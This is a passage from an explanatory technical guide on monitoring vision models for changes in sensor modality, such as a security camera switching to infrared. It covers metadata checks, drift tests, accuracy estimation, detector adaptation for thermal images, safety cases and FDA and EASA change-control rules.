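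Free-text fields are less reliable. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Series Description field named the view direction in only 56.5% of 22,274 cases. Relying on it would have labelled a side view as a frontal one in 2.9% of the cases that had an entry. *Revisiting Integration of Image and Metadata for DICOM Series Classification* (2026) explains that manufacturers fill in the fields differently, staff often edit them by hand, and the names rarely follow a standard. An older white paper, *Medical Image Data and Datasets in the Era of Machine Learning*, warns that software for removing patients' identities can also delete technical fields.

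A rule that requires the Modality field to match the file type can reject a valid image with correct codes. Innolitics, a company that publishes a searchable version of the standard, gives the example of a fluoroscopy machine (which makes moving X-ray pictures) that saves a file of the angiography type. The Modality field may then contain the code for fluoroscopy.

A missing entry should count as a failed check, because otherwise images of unknown origin get through. *Implementation and prospective real-time evaluation of a generalized system for in-clinic deployment* describes a hospital system that works this way. Its liver model automatically receives only CT files from a chosen set of scanners with one exact study description. This keeps out images from untested scanners, but a small change in how staff type the description would keep out suitable images too. Clinicians can also send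 images to a model by hand, which may bypass the rules.

The software version in the image headers changed with the software upgrade in Aberdeen, so an automatic comparison could have raised an alarm that day. Checking the Modality field in the same headers would not have caught the upgrade, since the images were mammograms before and after it.

A program can also check whether the header fits the image. *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* (2026) uses MR-CLIP, a model that learns to match MRI scans with text versions of their metadata. A poor match suggests a wrong header. On artificially damaged headers, the method scored 0.997 for detecting large amounts of missing information and 0.981 for detecting seriously wrong categories, where 1 is perfect. Subtle errors were harder to detect. The test covered only MRI, so the method's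 ability to recognise an entirely different kind of image remains untested.

A vision-language model given both the image and the header can reach different decisions depending on how it receives them, a problem that a fixed rule doesn't have. *Same Evidence, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested models on pairs of CT series with headers that falsely marked a pair as complete. The models' decisions depended on, for instance, whether the header came in the same prompt as the image or after the model's first answer.

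### Looking for signs in the pixels

A frame with no usable metadata may still show what kind of camera took it. The yard's night frames have equal values in all three channels, so a program can check for them by subtracting the smallest channel value from the largest at every pixel. Video compression can introduce small differences, and a coloured clock in the corner introduces large ones, so a practical rule might flag a frame if the difference is at most 3 in 98% of its pixels.

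This catches near-infrared and thermal frames that software has copied into three channels, but it can't distinguish the two. It also flags ordinary black-and-white photographs. That hardly matters in the yard, because the colour camera never produces any, but it would be a nuisance for a service that accepts pictures from the public.

False-colour thermal images pass the check because their channels differ, but counting colours can catch them. An 8-bit grey image has at most 256 grey levels, and a colour scale replaces each level with one colour, so the false-colour version has at most 256 colours. A detailed colour photograph usually has many thousands. Compression adds in-between colours, so the count works best on the original file.

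The table shows the results for uncompressed 8-bit images without clocks or logos.

| Image | Equal channels? | At most 256 colours? |
|---|---|---|
| Near-infrared night frame | Yes | Yes |
| Thermal frame in copied grey | Yes | Yes |
| Thermal frame in false colour | No | Yes |
| Black-and-white photograph | Yes | Yes |
| Daytime colour frame | No | Usually no |
| Daytime frame with the infrared-blocking filter stuck open | No | Usually no |

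Neither check detects the stuck filter. If the camera stays in day mode, infrared adds to the red, green and blue readings and distorts the colours, but the channels still differ. The owner could compare the frame's average colour with its usual range, although a large red lorry might also trigger an alarm.

A file with one channel or 14-bit readings clearly didn't come from the usual colour camera. These signs disappear if software copies the single channel into three or reduces the readings to 8 bits before the frame reaches the detector, so the checks for them belong at the start of the pipeline.

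### Training a classifier to name the modality

Fixed rules become awkward when compression, overlays and colour scales vary, but a small neural network can learn the differences from examples. Labelling the examples takes little work, because the owner knows which camera took each picture and nobody has to draw boxes around people. The training set should include thermal images in both grey and false colour, and colour images taken by day and night.

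High accuracy on images from a single modality doesn't show that a classifier can tell modalities apart. *Evaluation of standardized DICOM labels assigned by a hybrid AI tool* reports that a labelling tool named the modality correctly for all 297 images of heads and all 303 images of facial bones. All 600 were CT images, so a tool that always answered "CT" would have done equally well. A useful test needs several modalities, and cameras that the classifier didn't train on. If every thermal training image shows a motorway and every colour one shows a car park, the classifier may learn to distinguish the scenes instead of the sensors.

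The classifier's main weakness is that it can't correctly label a sensor type outside its list. Suppose its only options are "colour", "near infrared" and "thermal", and somebody installs a depth camera. If the classifier picks "thermal", the owner gets a useful alarm that names the wrong sensor. If it picks "colour", the depth image goes to the person detector without an alarm.

Adding an "other" class to the modality classifier, with examples such as X-rays and radar images, helps only if the new sensor's images resemble those examples. Another option is to apply an OOD score to the classifier, but this brings back the weaknesses of those scores. Recognising a modality is also much easier than interpreting its images, as *ThermEval* showed for vision-language models and thermal images.

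*Revisiting Integration of Image and Metadata for DICOM Series Classification* combines the image and its header in one classifier, which can handle headers with missing fields. For the yard, it may be better to classify the image without its metadata and then compare the two, because a combined classifier could hide a disagreement between them. If the camera reports day mode but the classifier labels the image "near infrared", the mismatch points to a fault, such as a filter that hasn't moved back.

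### Comparing batches of images

Unlike the checks so far, a two-sample test does not require anyone to anticipate what will change. It compares a reference batch, such as 500 frames on which the detector worked well, with a recent batch, and tests whether both could have come from the same distribution. The result is a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if nothing had changed. An owner who raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.05 will get a false alarm in about 5% of tests when nothing has changed.

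Comparing raw pixels works poorly, so the usual first step is to reduce each image to a shorter list of numbers. These can be the model's output probabilities or features from a neural network. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) then measures how different the two batches are:

MMD² = [1 ÷ (m² − m)] × Σ κ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 ÷ (n² − n)] × Σ κ(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ) − [2 ÷ (mn)] × Σ κ(xᵢ, x′ⱼ).

The m reference images have features x, and the n recent images have features x′. The first two sums each cover all pairs of different images within one batch, and the last covers all pairs with one image from each batch. The kernel κ measures the similarity between two lists of features. A common choice is e^(−d² ÷ σ), where d is the distance between the lists and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. This kernel is 1 for identical features and approaches 0 for very different ones.

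MMD² is the average similarity within the reference batch, plus the average within the recent batch, minus twice the average between the batches. Suppose these averages are 0.70 for pairs of day frames, 0.68 for pairs of night frames and 0.40 for mixed pairs. MMD² is then 0.70 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.40 = 0.58. With two batches of ordinary day frames, all three averages would be about 0.70 and MMD² would be close to 0.

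To find out whether 0.58 is unusually large, the program mixes all the frames, divides them at random into two new batches and recalculates MMD². It repeats this many times. If 20 of 1,000 random divisions give a value of 0.58 or more, the p-value is about 0.02.

Another test trains a classifier on half of each batch to tell the batches apart, then tries it on the other half. If there is no difference to learn, the classifier can only guess. With 50 test frames from each batch, guessing gets 50 of the 100 right on average, and gets 61 or more right less than 2% of the time. So a score of 61 would be fairly good evidence of a change. Ben-David and colleagues estimate the divergence between two domains in a closely related way.

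A third approach compares the model's output probabilities on reference and recent frames, one class at a time, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If "person" has a probability below 0.2 in 60% of reference frames and 85% of recent ones, the gap at 0.2 is 25 percentage points. Testing several classes makes a false alarm more likely, so each test needs a stricter significance threshold. With three classes, the common Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017.

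In their early and influential study *Failing Loudly* (2019), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared such tests. They altered sets of small pictures of digits and everyday objects, for example by adding noise, rotating the pictures or removing some of one class. The table gives each test's detection rate, as a percentage, averaged over all the alterations, including very slight ones.

| Test | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
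|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities, class by class | 19 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| MMD on features from an untrained network | 20 | 43 | 61 | – |
| MMD on raw pixels | 14 | 28 | 55 | – |
| Classifier trained to separate the batches | 1 | 21 | 51 | 67 |

Comparing output probabilities worked best overall, and a deployed classifier already calculates them. With 100 new images, this test detected 82% of the large changes but only 14% of the small ones. It detected 64% of the changes that affected all 100 images and 25% of those that affected one in ten. An owner with many cameras should therefore test each one separately, because one infrared camera among 50 would hardly alter a combined batch.

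Later work on medical images reached a different conclusion about testing a model's outputs. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) changed the mix of scanners in batches of 250 mammography examinations. A test on the outputs of a breast-density classifier detected only 25% of these changes, while MMD tests on features from trained networks detected at least 80%. The results probably differ because many of the 2019 alterations damaged the pictures or changed how common each class was, which directly affects a model's answers. A different scanner can change how an image looks without much changing the predicted breast density.

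The best features often came from networks that had learned without labels, and even one trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs worked well on medical images. Outputs were better at detecting changes in how common a disease was, so Roschewitz and colleagues recommend testing both features and outputs. To tell the two kinds of change apart, their program estimates how common each class is in the new batch, resamples the reference batch to match, and compares the features again. If the difference disappears, label shift is enough to explain it, but if it remains, the images themselves have changed. With 500 images, or 250 examinations for mammography, this method correctly identified changes of scanner or image source in 89% of cases on average.

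In the yard, this could help distinguish the switch to infrared from the staff going home, although both happen at 5 p.m. Day frames matched to the infrared frames by number of people would still be in colour, so the method should detect that the images have changed. It is harder to tell whether fewer people are also present, because the detector that counts them may be missing some.

The program should also keep related images together when it mixes them at random. Roschewitz and colleagues did this with mammography examinations, each of which contained four pictures of the same patient. Mixing them separately would treat four similar pictures as independent evidence and cause too many false alarms. The program should keep consecutive video frames together for the same reason.

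Other studies favour trained classifiers over fixed measures such as MMD. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, describes a retinal-screening study in which classifier-based tests consistently outperformed the other methods. However, these tests need more computation because the owner has to train a new classifier for every batch.

None of these studies tested a change from visible light to infrared. That change should be easy to detect from features because it affects every frame, but a test that compares infrared evening frames with a daytime reference will raise an alarm every evening. The owner therefore needs a separate reference batch for each approved mode. Frequent testing also adds false alarms. An hourly test at a significance level of 0.05 gives an average of 1.2 false alarms a day when nothing has changed.

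### Why a difference doesn't show lost accuracy

A two-sample test compares images or outputs without using the correct answers, so it can't show whether the model has become less accurate. Rabanser and colleagues used pictures of objects on a turntable, with one side of each object in the reference batch and the other side in the new one. The tests found an obvious difference, but the classifier was as accurate as before. With enough images, a test can also detect a change too small to matter. The same tests even detected a difference between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits, where the sixes lean slightly differently.

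*The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) found that a change of scanner lowered performance in 11 of 14 combinations of dataset, task and scanners. The losses were greatest for MRI and smallest for CT. An alarm about a new scanner is therefore a good reason to measure accuracy, though performance did not fall in the other three combinations.

The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the system is safe either. If the yard detector misses ten people and draws ten boxes around bushes, the number of boxes stays the same, and a test on the outputs may not detect the failure. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, point out that a model can be wrong even on familiar images. Like Averly and Chao, they would judge a monitor by how many wrong predictions it catches.

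Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the images that the batch classifier most confidently assigns to the new batch, then checking the model's answers on them. They needed labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images, or 10 to 100 labels for 10,000 images. Because these images differ most from the reference, the model may look worse on them than it is on the whole batch.

Some methods try to estimate accuracy without new labels. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) starts with labelled images of the familiar kind. If a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 day frames right, ATC finds the confidence level that 900 of the 1,000 frames exceed, say 0.7. If only 600 of 1,000 night frames exceed 0.7, the estimated accuracy at night is 60%. The estimate is useful only if confidence falls along with accuracy. A classifier that confidently labels every infrared frame "empty yard" would get a high accuracy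 estimate, even if most of those labels were wrong. Another method, Agreement, predicts the accuracy of several models from how often they agree, but the prediction could be wrong if they all make the same mistake.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten such methods with 1,444 models and 29 datasets. For each dataset, they measured how well each method ranked the models, using a rank correlation in which 1 is a perfect order and 0 means no relationship. They called a method effective if it scored above 0.7. The table gives results for two of the better methods on five of the datasets.

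| Test images | ATC | Agreement | Effective methods (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.951 | 0.991 | 9 |
| Artworks and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 0.742 | 0.926 | 4 |
| Tissue images from other hospitals (Camelyon17) | 0.296 | −0.637 | 2 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0 |
| Wildlife cameras (TerraInc) | 0.370 | 0.422 | 0 |

Most methods worked on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had used most often, but none worked on either set of wildlife pictures. Those two sets test new camera locations, and none of the 29 sets tests a new sensor modality. Still, the poor results suggest that these methods may fail on other outdoor cameras.

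Even a high rank correlation wouldn't tell the yard owner how accurate a model is. If three models have true accuracies of 50, 60 and 70% and a method estimates 80, 85 and 90%, it ranks them correctly, but every estimate is at least 20 points too high. The method could help the owner choose a model for the night, but not judge whether the best one is good enough. These methods also estimate classifier accuracy, so they don't directly measure how many people a detector misses.

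### How many alarms are false

A check on single frames can perform well in tests and still produce mostly false alarms, because new sensors are rare. Suppose a system processes a million frames, and 1,000 of them come from a new modality. A check that detects 95% of the new frames and wrongly flags 5% of the others gives

correct alarms = 0.95 × 1,000 = 950

false alarms = 0.05 × 999,000 = 49,950.

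Only 950 of 50,900 alarms, or about 1.9%, are correct, so a guard who had to check them all would soon stop paying attention.

A new sensor usually affects a whole run of frames from one camera, so the system can wait for several flags. Suppose it raises an alarm only if it flags at least 10 of 20 frames from the same camera. If each ordinary frame has a 5% chance of a false flag, independently of the others, the probability of at least 10 in a window of 20 is

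Σ C(20, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 10 to 20,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 20. The result is about 0.000000011, or roughly one false alarm in 100 million windows. The rule would still detect almost every window that consists entirely of new frames, since it expects 19 flags and needs only 10.

The improvement depends on the frames being independent, and consecutive video frames are not. At ten frames a second, 20 frames cover two seconds. If the check wrongly flags one frame because of low sun or a muddy lens, it will probably flag the next 19 for the same reason. In the extreme case, all 20 frames always get the same result. The false-alarm rate per window is then 5%, the same as for a single frame, so waiting for 10 flags does not reduce it.

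In a less extreme example, there is mist in the yard 2% of the time, and the check flags half of the misty frames but only 4% of the others. The overall false-flag rate is still about 5%, but during mist a window has a 59% chance of reaching 10 flags. About 1.2% of all windows therefore give a false alarm, which is about a million times the rate for independent frames. Of the roughly 50,000 windows in a million frames, nearly 600 would give false alarms. The 1,000 new frames fill only 50 windows, so about 8% of the alarms would be right.

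Rabanser and colleagues list correlation between frames taken close together in time as an open problem for batch tests too. Spacing frames further apart reduces this correlation, but mist can last for hours, and wider spacing delays the alarm. At one frame a minute, the rule needs at least ten minutes to collect 10 flags, and a camera near a road may switch modes and switch back in less time.

The owner can measure the real false-alarm rate by running the complete rule on several weeks of ordinary footage, including bad weather, and counting the alarms. If the camera reports its filter position, the owner doesn't need a statistical test to detect the routine switch at dusk.

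## Adapting the model and approving the new sensor

The yard owner can tell from the filter position that the camera has switched to infrared, but still has to decide what to do with the frames. Ferreira and colleagues found that most studies of monitoring don't investigate what should happen after a warning. The owner can withhold the boxes, send the frames to a person, use another sensor or bring back the colour picture. All of these have drawbacks, so in the long run it may be better to adapt the detector to infrared and approve it for night use.

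### Responding to an alarm

The simplest response is to withhold the boxes. But a screen without boxes looks just like an empty yard, so the screen must also show that detection is off. Withholding the boxes also discards correct detections: if the detector still finds 60 of 100 people in infrared, the guard loses all 60 alerts. A compromise is to keep showing the boxes with a warning. The guard can then check whatever a box marks, without assuming that the yard is empty when no boxes appear.

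A guard can check the frames if he is free and the alarms are rare enough. Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), warns in a conference paper that a human "in the loop" needs training, clear alerts and a workable way to override the system.

Another sensor helps only if its own software works. An owner who switches to a thermal camera without a tested thermal detector is replacing one unfamiliar kind of image with another. A light barrier at the gate avoids this problem, but it can't tell a person from a fox. Ferreira and colleagues similarly argue that a car that brakes hard for every object its laser sensor detects is too cautious to be useful, because it should stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow down for another vehicle.

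The owner could restore the old camera mode by lighting the yard with white lamps and keeping the infrared-blocking filter in place. The lamps use power and may annoy the neighbours, and a lit yard at night still looks different from the yard by day. Without the lamps, forcing the camera into day mode could produce nearly black frames, and the detector may do worse on those than on infrared frames.

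A moving car has no fallback as simple as switching the boxes off. The usual responses are to return control to the driver or brake. Ferreira and colleagues point out that returning control is dangerous when there is little time to react, and braking may be unsafe on a motorway. At 108 km/h, a car travels 150 metres in the five seconds a driver might need to take over. *Driving Through Uncertainty* (2025) adds that emergency stops disrupt traffic and fixed rules cope badly with rare situations. If a safe stop relies on the car's perception, a sensor failure can also cause the stop to fail.

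A car leaving its operational design domain is worse still if nobody notices. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a hypothetical car that can still drive outside its domain but can no longer perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, the action that brings it to a safe state. If a fault then occurs, whether the car can stop safely may depend on luck. Near a boundary, such as a 250-millisecond limit on system delay, the car could cross in and out many times unnoticed. A day-and-night camera that keeps switching modes causes the same difficulty.

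### Updating the normalisation statistics

The cheapest adaptation leaves all the learned weights alone and changes only the means and standard deviations stored in the batch normalisation layers. The owner runs infrared frames through the network, measures the activations and calculates

new value = (1 − ρ) × stored value + ρ × infrared value,

where ρ, from 0 to 1, controls how far the statistics move. In the earlier example of a channel silenced by its old statistics, the normalised infrared output centred on −2.4. With ρ = 1, it centres on 0 again and about half of the values pass the ReLU. With ρ = 0.5, the stored mean falls only from 2.0 to 1.4 and the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.35. The output then centres on about −1.7, which is only a partial repair.

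Updating the normalization statistics requires no labels, but it can't undo reversed contrast, because subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation never changes which of two values is larger. If a channel responds more strongly to a hedge than to a person, it still will after the update.

The choice of frames also matters, because statistics computed on a quiet night reflect an empty yard. Since the camera returns to colour every morning, the owner should also keep separate statistics for each mode and use the filter position to select between them.

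### Fine-tuning and averaging the weights

Fine-tuning can change how the network responds to infrared edges and shapes, but it requires labelled images. In the WiSE-OD experiments, Medeiros and colleagues had 12,025 training images from LLVIP and 4,129 from FLIR. They trained on 80% of these and used the rest to decide when to stop. Training usually took only 10 to 20 passes through the images, so labelling would probably cost most owners more than the training itself.

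Fine-tuning makes detectors much better on clean thermal images, but it can make them worse on some degraded ones. Medeiros and colleagues applied 14 artificial corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and reduced contrast, to the LLVIP test images at the highest severity. Fine-tuning raised Faster R-CNN's average AP50 on the corrupted images from 40.96 zero-shot to 56.40, but the fine-tuned detector did worse than the original in snow, in fog, and when the brightness or contrast changed.

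WiSE-OD tries to keep the strengths of both detectors by averaging their weights:

θ = (1 − λ) × θ(original) + λ × θ(fine-tuned).

Here θ stands for all the weights of a network, and λ is the share given to the fine-tuned weights. If a weight is 0.40 in the original network and 0.60 in the fine-tuned one, it becomes 0.50 with λ = 0.5 and 0.44 with λ = 0.2. The result is a single network that needs no further training and runs as fast as the original. Averaging can work here because the fine-tuned network started from the original's weights, whereas averaging two networks trained separately would usually produce nonsense.

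The table gives AP50 for Faster R-CNN on LLVIP.

| Thermal test images | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Averaged, λ = 0.2 | Averaged, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 71.21 | 93.68 | 93.88 | 96.06 |
| Average of 14 corruptions | 40.96 | 56.40 | 75.82 | 75.08 |
| Fog | 59.60 | 50.90 | 89.79 | 84.51 |
| Snow | 33.65 | 13.46 | 67.67 | 65.97 |
| Pixelation | 3.95 | 87.69 | 66.27 | 85.06 |
| Reduced contrast | 47.48 | 0.00 | 50.59 | 10.57 |

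With the default of equal shares, the averaged detector beat both of the models it combined on clean images and on 12 of the 14 corruptions. FCOS and RetinaNet also improved, averaging 76.50 and 73.69 across the corruptions, compared with about 61 for each after fine-tuning alone.

Contrast was the serious exception: the original detector scored 47.48, the fine-tuned one found almost nothing, and the equal average reached only 10.57. An owner who looked only at the mean of 75.08 would miss this failure. Low contrast is a realistic problem for a thermal camera, as the example of the lorry's hot engine showed.

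Reducing the fine-tuned share λ to 0.2 raised the contrast score to 50.59 but lowered the score on clean images by about two points. The score on pixelated images also fell, so no single λ was best for every condition. Medeiros and colleagues recommend 0.5 as a general default. They say it does best with fog and changes in brightness, but in their own results 0.2 scored slightly higher for brightness and five points higher for fog. An owner should choose λ on separate validation images that include low contrast, because choosing it on the test images inflates the final score.

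On FLIR, where the researchers used much milder corruption, equal averaging raised the mean score under corruption from 44.80 to 50.52. It also did well under reduced contrast, scoring 78.36 compared with 54.59 zero-shot. The failure on LLVIP may therefore be limited to extreme corruption.

Medeiros and colleagues used only artificial corruptions, which they acknowledge may not represent the noise of particular hardware or extreme weather. They also didn't test the averaged detector on colour images, so the yard owner could keep the original detector for the day and use the averaged one at night.

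### Learning from artificial images and paired cameras

If labelled infrared images are too expensive, software can turn labelled colour photographs into artificial infrared ones. *Thermal-Det* (Ranasinghe, Schenck and colleagues, 2026) did this with more than a million photographs. The objects stayed in the same places, so the existing boxes around them still fitted. *Thermal-Det* also removed words such as "red" and "sunlit" from the captions, since thermal images don't show colour or lighting.

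A photograph doesn't record whether a parked car's engine is warm, so an artificial infrared image made from it may show the wrong temperature. Maheshwari and colleagues think realistic thermal simulation is not yet feasible. Training on artificial images might still help if it makes the network rely less on colour and texture, but testing on them can't replace testing on real infrared images.

Translation can also go the other way, turning each incoming infrared frame into an imitation colour photograph for the old detector. This leaves the detector unchanged but adds a second network that can make its own mistakes. If that network renders a person as part of a hedge, the detector is unlikely to find the person.

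Distillation uses real infrared images without labels. A teacher network receives a colour image, a student receives the infrared image of the same scene, and training makes the student's output resemble the teacher's. In *Thermal-Det*, the teacher is a detector trained on colour images, and its weights stay frozen. The student learns to match the teacher's boxes, internal features and confidence in each class.

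The penalty for a wrong box is 1 minus the generalised IoU, which is the ordinary IoU minus the share of the smallest enclosing rectangle that neither box covers. For the overlapping boxes in the earlier example, with an IoU of one third, the enclosing rectangle has no uncovered area and the penalty is 0.67. If the same boxes, each 100 pixels wide, are moved so that their left edges are 300 pixels apart, the IoU is 0 and half of the enclosing rectangle is uncovered, so the penalty is 1 − (0 − 0.5) = 1.5. A penalty based only on IoU would be 1 for every pair of separate boxes, so it wouldn't help the student move its box closer.

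The next table compares *Thermal-Det* with Grounding DINO, the colour-trained detector that its final version is based on. Neither had trained on labelled thermal images. The scores are AP50 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Thermal dataset | Grounding DINO | Thermal-Det |
|---|---|---|
| FLIR-Aligned | 63.6 | 66.4 |
| FLIR-V2 | 14.4 | 17.3 |
| CAMEL | 72.9 | 75.8 |

These gains are modest for so much training. On CAMEL, the score at the stricter 75% overlap fell from 54.3 to 52.5, so the boxes may have become less exact. On one further dataset, a different colour-trained detector scored slightly higher.

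In a breakdown on validation images, distillation added 2.1 points of average precision on FLIR-Aligned and 1.2 on CAMEL, measured over several overlap thresholds. Learning to describe the images and objects in words added 4.0 and 2.6 points, respectively. The breakdown doesn't isolate the effect of the artificial images.

Results also varied widely between classes. By the same measure, detection of people in FLIR-V2 scored 36.6, compared with 51.2 for a version of Grounding DINO fine-tuned on labelled thermal images. Detection of motorcycles and traffic lights scored only 0.6. Ranasinghe and colleagues attribute the low scores to small objects and weak thermal contrast, and report similar patterns even with full labelling. An owner who needs those classes may therefore need a sharper thermal camera or a colour one, not just more labels.

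*AnyThermal* distils general features instead of bounding boxes. It compares summaries of whole images, so the thermal and colour pairs don't have to line up pixel by pixel and are easier to collect.

In one test, the networks had to match a thermal image to a colour photograph of the same place. On city streets, the original DINOv2 ranked a correct photograph first in 27.21% of cases, and the distilled version did so in 75.39%. But SALAD, a colour-trained place-recognition system, reached 76.97%. With a similar specialised component added, the distilled network reached 81.11%, about 4 points above the best colour-trained system. Indoors, the same comparison gave 38.94% and 53.17%.

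To segment MFNet's thermal driving scenes, the researchers froze the distilled network and DINOv2 and trained only a small final component on labelled images. The distilled network reached an mIoU of 53.47%, compared with 45.46% for DINOv2. The relative error in estimating distances from thermal images fell only from 0.0905 to 0.0883.

More training pairs didn't always help. When Maheshwari and colleagues distilled the network only on aerial night images, it did worse on city streets than the original DINOv2. Adding more city datasets brought little further improvement, but adding a varied collection of indoor, off-road and urban scenes helped on all the tasks.

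A colour-trained teacher also needs enough light. Maheshwari and colleagues left out a large off-road dataset because many of its scenes were too dark for the teacher. The yard owner could mount a second camera, one without an infrared-blocking filter, beside the first, record pairs of images by day and use the old detector's boxes as labels for the new camera's images. But a yard looks different in near infrared under sunlight than under infrared lamps, and the student would copy the old detector's mistakes. The final test therefore has to use real night frames labelled by people.

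### What a safety case has to cover

Even after the detector's score improves, safety engineers need a safety case to decide whether to rely on it at night. Hodge and colleagues describe a safety case as documented evidence together with a structured chain of arguments. Engineers start from the requirements for the whole system and work out what each component must do, such as finding pedestrians. Independent testers then use data that the developers didn't train on to check whether the component meets its requirements in the specified environment.

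The claims hold only inside the operational design domain, so the safety case has to state the sensor and conditions exactly. "Works with outdoor cameras" is too vague. For the yard, the main entries might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Sensor | Camera model and firmware, colour mode, near-infrared mode with 0.85 μm lamps |
| Image processing | 8-bit frames of a fixed size, grey copied into three channels |
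| Scene | People on foot within 30 metres, in dry weather or rain but not fog |
| Requirement | Finds at least 99% of people in each mode |
| Response outside these limits | Screen shows "detection off" and the guard gets an alert |

The requirement determines how much testing is necessary. If the detector missed 1% of people, the probability of it finding all of 299 people would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 0.05. A test with 299 people and no misses is therefore fairly good evidence that the miss rate is below 1%, while a test with 30 people is not. Ten frames of one person crossing the yard don't count as ten independent tests. Daytime results don't count towards the night requirement, so each mode needs its own 299 people.

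Hodge and colleagues say that approval should come before deployment, and that the safety case needs to be maintained for as long as the system is in use. The system should keep checking that it meets its requirements and record any violations. Its developers also need an update strategy that sets out how to respond immediately to an alarm, assess its impact and correct the problem.

A change to any entry in the table should require at least some retesting. The dusk switch doesn't need fresh approval every evening if the safety case already covers both modes. Replacing the camera with a thermal one should require full revalidation, because none of the old images show what the new sensor records. New firmware may need only a short test on a fixed set of scenes, followed by a larger one if the results differ. Skipping that test would be risky, since a software upgrade alone disrupted the mammography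 program in Aberdeen. Fine-tuning or averaging the detector's weights also changes the system, so the resulting detector needs testing in every mode where the owner plans to use it.

### Binding rules and advice

US law governs some of these decisions for medical devices. McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that manufacturers generally have to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again if a software change could significantly alter a device's safety and effectiveness. Mondaq's *FDA Finalizes PCCP Guidance for AI Enabled Medical Devices* adds that a 2022 law, the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, provided for predetermined change control plans. In such a plan, the manufacturer describes future changes, and the FDA reviews them together with the device. The manufacturer then doesn't need a new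 application for each change the plan covers.

The current guidance on these plans, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan contain:

1. a description of the planned changes
2. the methods for developing, validating and introducing them
3. an assessment of their impact.

The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA as saying that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". A manufacturer can therefore propose another way to organise a plan, but can't use the guidance to avoid an application the law requires.

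Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, list wider input compatibility among the changes a plan may cover. A plan for a mammography program could, for example, name future software versions of an approved X-ray machine. For each version, it could require a set number of examinations, a recalculated threshold, and limits on missed cancers and unnecessary recalls. If the results fell outside those limits, the program would not be used with that version. Agreeing on these terms beforehand could prevent a delay like the one that left de Vries and colleagues with thresholds from older data.

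Planned changes must also stay within the device's intended use. Moving from one mammography machine to another could qualify, but replacing mammograms with thermal images probably wouldn't, because the program would be diagnosing from a different physical quantity. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

Much of the detailed material on AI in European aviation is still at the proposal stage. EASA's conference paper calls for evidence that a system works safely within its "declared operational domain". It suggests that authorities ask applicants where that domain ends, what the system shouldn't be used for, and how they will detect changes in the data after deployment. The paper presents these as suggestions for discussion, not as a model for other countries to copy unchanged.

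| Text | Status |
|---|---|
| EU Artificial Intelligence Act | Binding law, with obligations that apply in phases |
| EASA's proposed amendment NPA 2025-07 | Proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation |
| EASA's AI Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance, released for consultation in June 2026 |

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA's framework gives developers limited guidance on translating the operating conditions of a whole system into a design domain for its AI component. An aircraft's operating conditions might include "landing at night", but the design domain for a vision model needs more specific details, such as the camera, its wavelength band, the exposure range and the smallest runway the model must recognise. If developers don't record these details, a replacement camera could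 meet the aircraft's operating conditions but fall outside the conditions in which they tested the model.

The owner can borrow the idea of a change plan from the FDA's rules and EASA's proposals, although neither was written for loading yards. Before the current camera breaks, the owner can write down which replacements are acceptable, which night scenes to test and how many missed people would rule a camera out. Until a replacement passes, the screen shows "detection off" and the guard watches the video himself.
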